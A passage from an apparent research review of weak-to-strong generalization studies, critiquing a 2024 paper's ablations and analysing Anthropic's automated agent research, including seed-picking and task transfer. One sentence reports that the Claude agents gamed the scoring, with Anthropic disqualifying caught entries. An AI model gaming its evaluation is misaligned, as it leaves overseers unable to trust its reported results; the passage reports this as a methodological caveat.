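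Tuning with correct labels can also make a method look better than it would be in practice. If the confidence loss beats naive fine-tuning only after such a search, the result is evidence that good settings exist, but someone with only weak labels might not find them.

### A study that bundles the techniques

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) combines the confidence loss, bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning in one framework, and might look like an independent confirmation of the first two. Its settings for the confidence loss match those in the 2023 paper, including an α of 0.75 for large models and a warm-up over the first 20% of training.

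They test the parts by removing one at a time:

| Part removed | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Generative fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The table has no row for the full method, so it cannot show how much any part contributes. It implies that removing bootstrapping hurt performance the most and removing generative fine-tuning hurt it the least. But according to the paper's caption, the confidence loss and generative fine-tuning are the most important parts.

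Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama also compare each technique with naive fine-tuning, but they give only p-values and don't say how many seeds they ran. For accuracy, the p-values are 0.03 for the confidence loss and 0.003 for bootstrapping, but a p-value doesn't measure the size of an improvement.

There are other reasons to give the paper very little weight as a replication. Its bootstrapping procedure, as printed, trains every intermediate model on the original weak labels, whereas bootstrapping normally trains each model on labels from the one before it. The paper also describes replacing the final layer of GPT-4 models accessed through OpenAI's public interface, which is hard to reconcile with the limits that Somerstep and colleagues met when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models. Finally, it lists as a key finding that the confidence loss raises median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, which is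 the 2023 result.

### What Anthropic's agents found by tuning

The largest tuning effort so far is Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The hand-tuned methods had reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Wen and colleagues then gave the same problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

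This suggests that low scores on preference data are not a hard limit, but it does not test either 2023 technique. One of the listed baselines is training on the weak labels that the supervisor is most confident about, which sounds similar to the confidence loss but uses the supervisor's confidence instead of the student's. Burns and colleagues also tried such filtering and found that it helped only when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. In one chart, Wen and colleagues label the 0.23 result as an implementation of the 2023 work, but their list of baselines includes neither the confidence loss nor bootstrapping.

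Some of the agents' methods are similar enough to the older ones to show how much the details may matter. One trained the student for two passes on the half of the examples with the most confident weak labels, then for three passes on all of them at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68, while no human-tuned baseline, including training on confident labels, got above 0.23. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for predictions that were confident and stayed consistent when the two responses swapped places. This reward is related to the confidence loss, but the method also reweighted the training data and combined 16 models trained with different seeds. Naive fine-tuning might also improve if it averaged 16 students, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding confidence.

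The scores are also probably too high, because unlimited scoring effectively made the test set a tuning set. The agents gamed the scoring too, though Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

Picking lucky seeds is the most relevant problem for replication. If accuracy varies by 0.8 points between seeds, the best of ten runs will be about 1.2 points above the average by chance. With a ten-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, that adds 12 points of PGR. A replication with new seeds would lose this gain, even if it copied every other setting.

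Transfer to new tasks is a better test, and the results were mixed. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the best human-tuned baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding.

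Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the second method's heavy reliance on answers the student gave before any training, which were much weaker on code. The confidence loss has a similar weakness, since it reinforces the student's own answers early in training. A setting that works on one task may therefore fail on another where the student starts out worse, and more tuning on the first task would not reveal this.

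The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration improved accuracy on helpfulness preferences by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical post gives its PGR as 0.78, well below the top score. The method uses the strong model's own preference to estimate how far to trust the weak label on each example, whereas the confidence loss uses the same α for every example. In the production data, the strong model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, because they asked the model to choose between A and B without reasoning first. A single trial of one method is too little evidence to tell whether the agents' gains carry over to large models,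 but it is a reason not to assume that a well-tuned result on a 4-billion-parameter student will.
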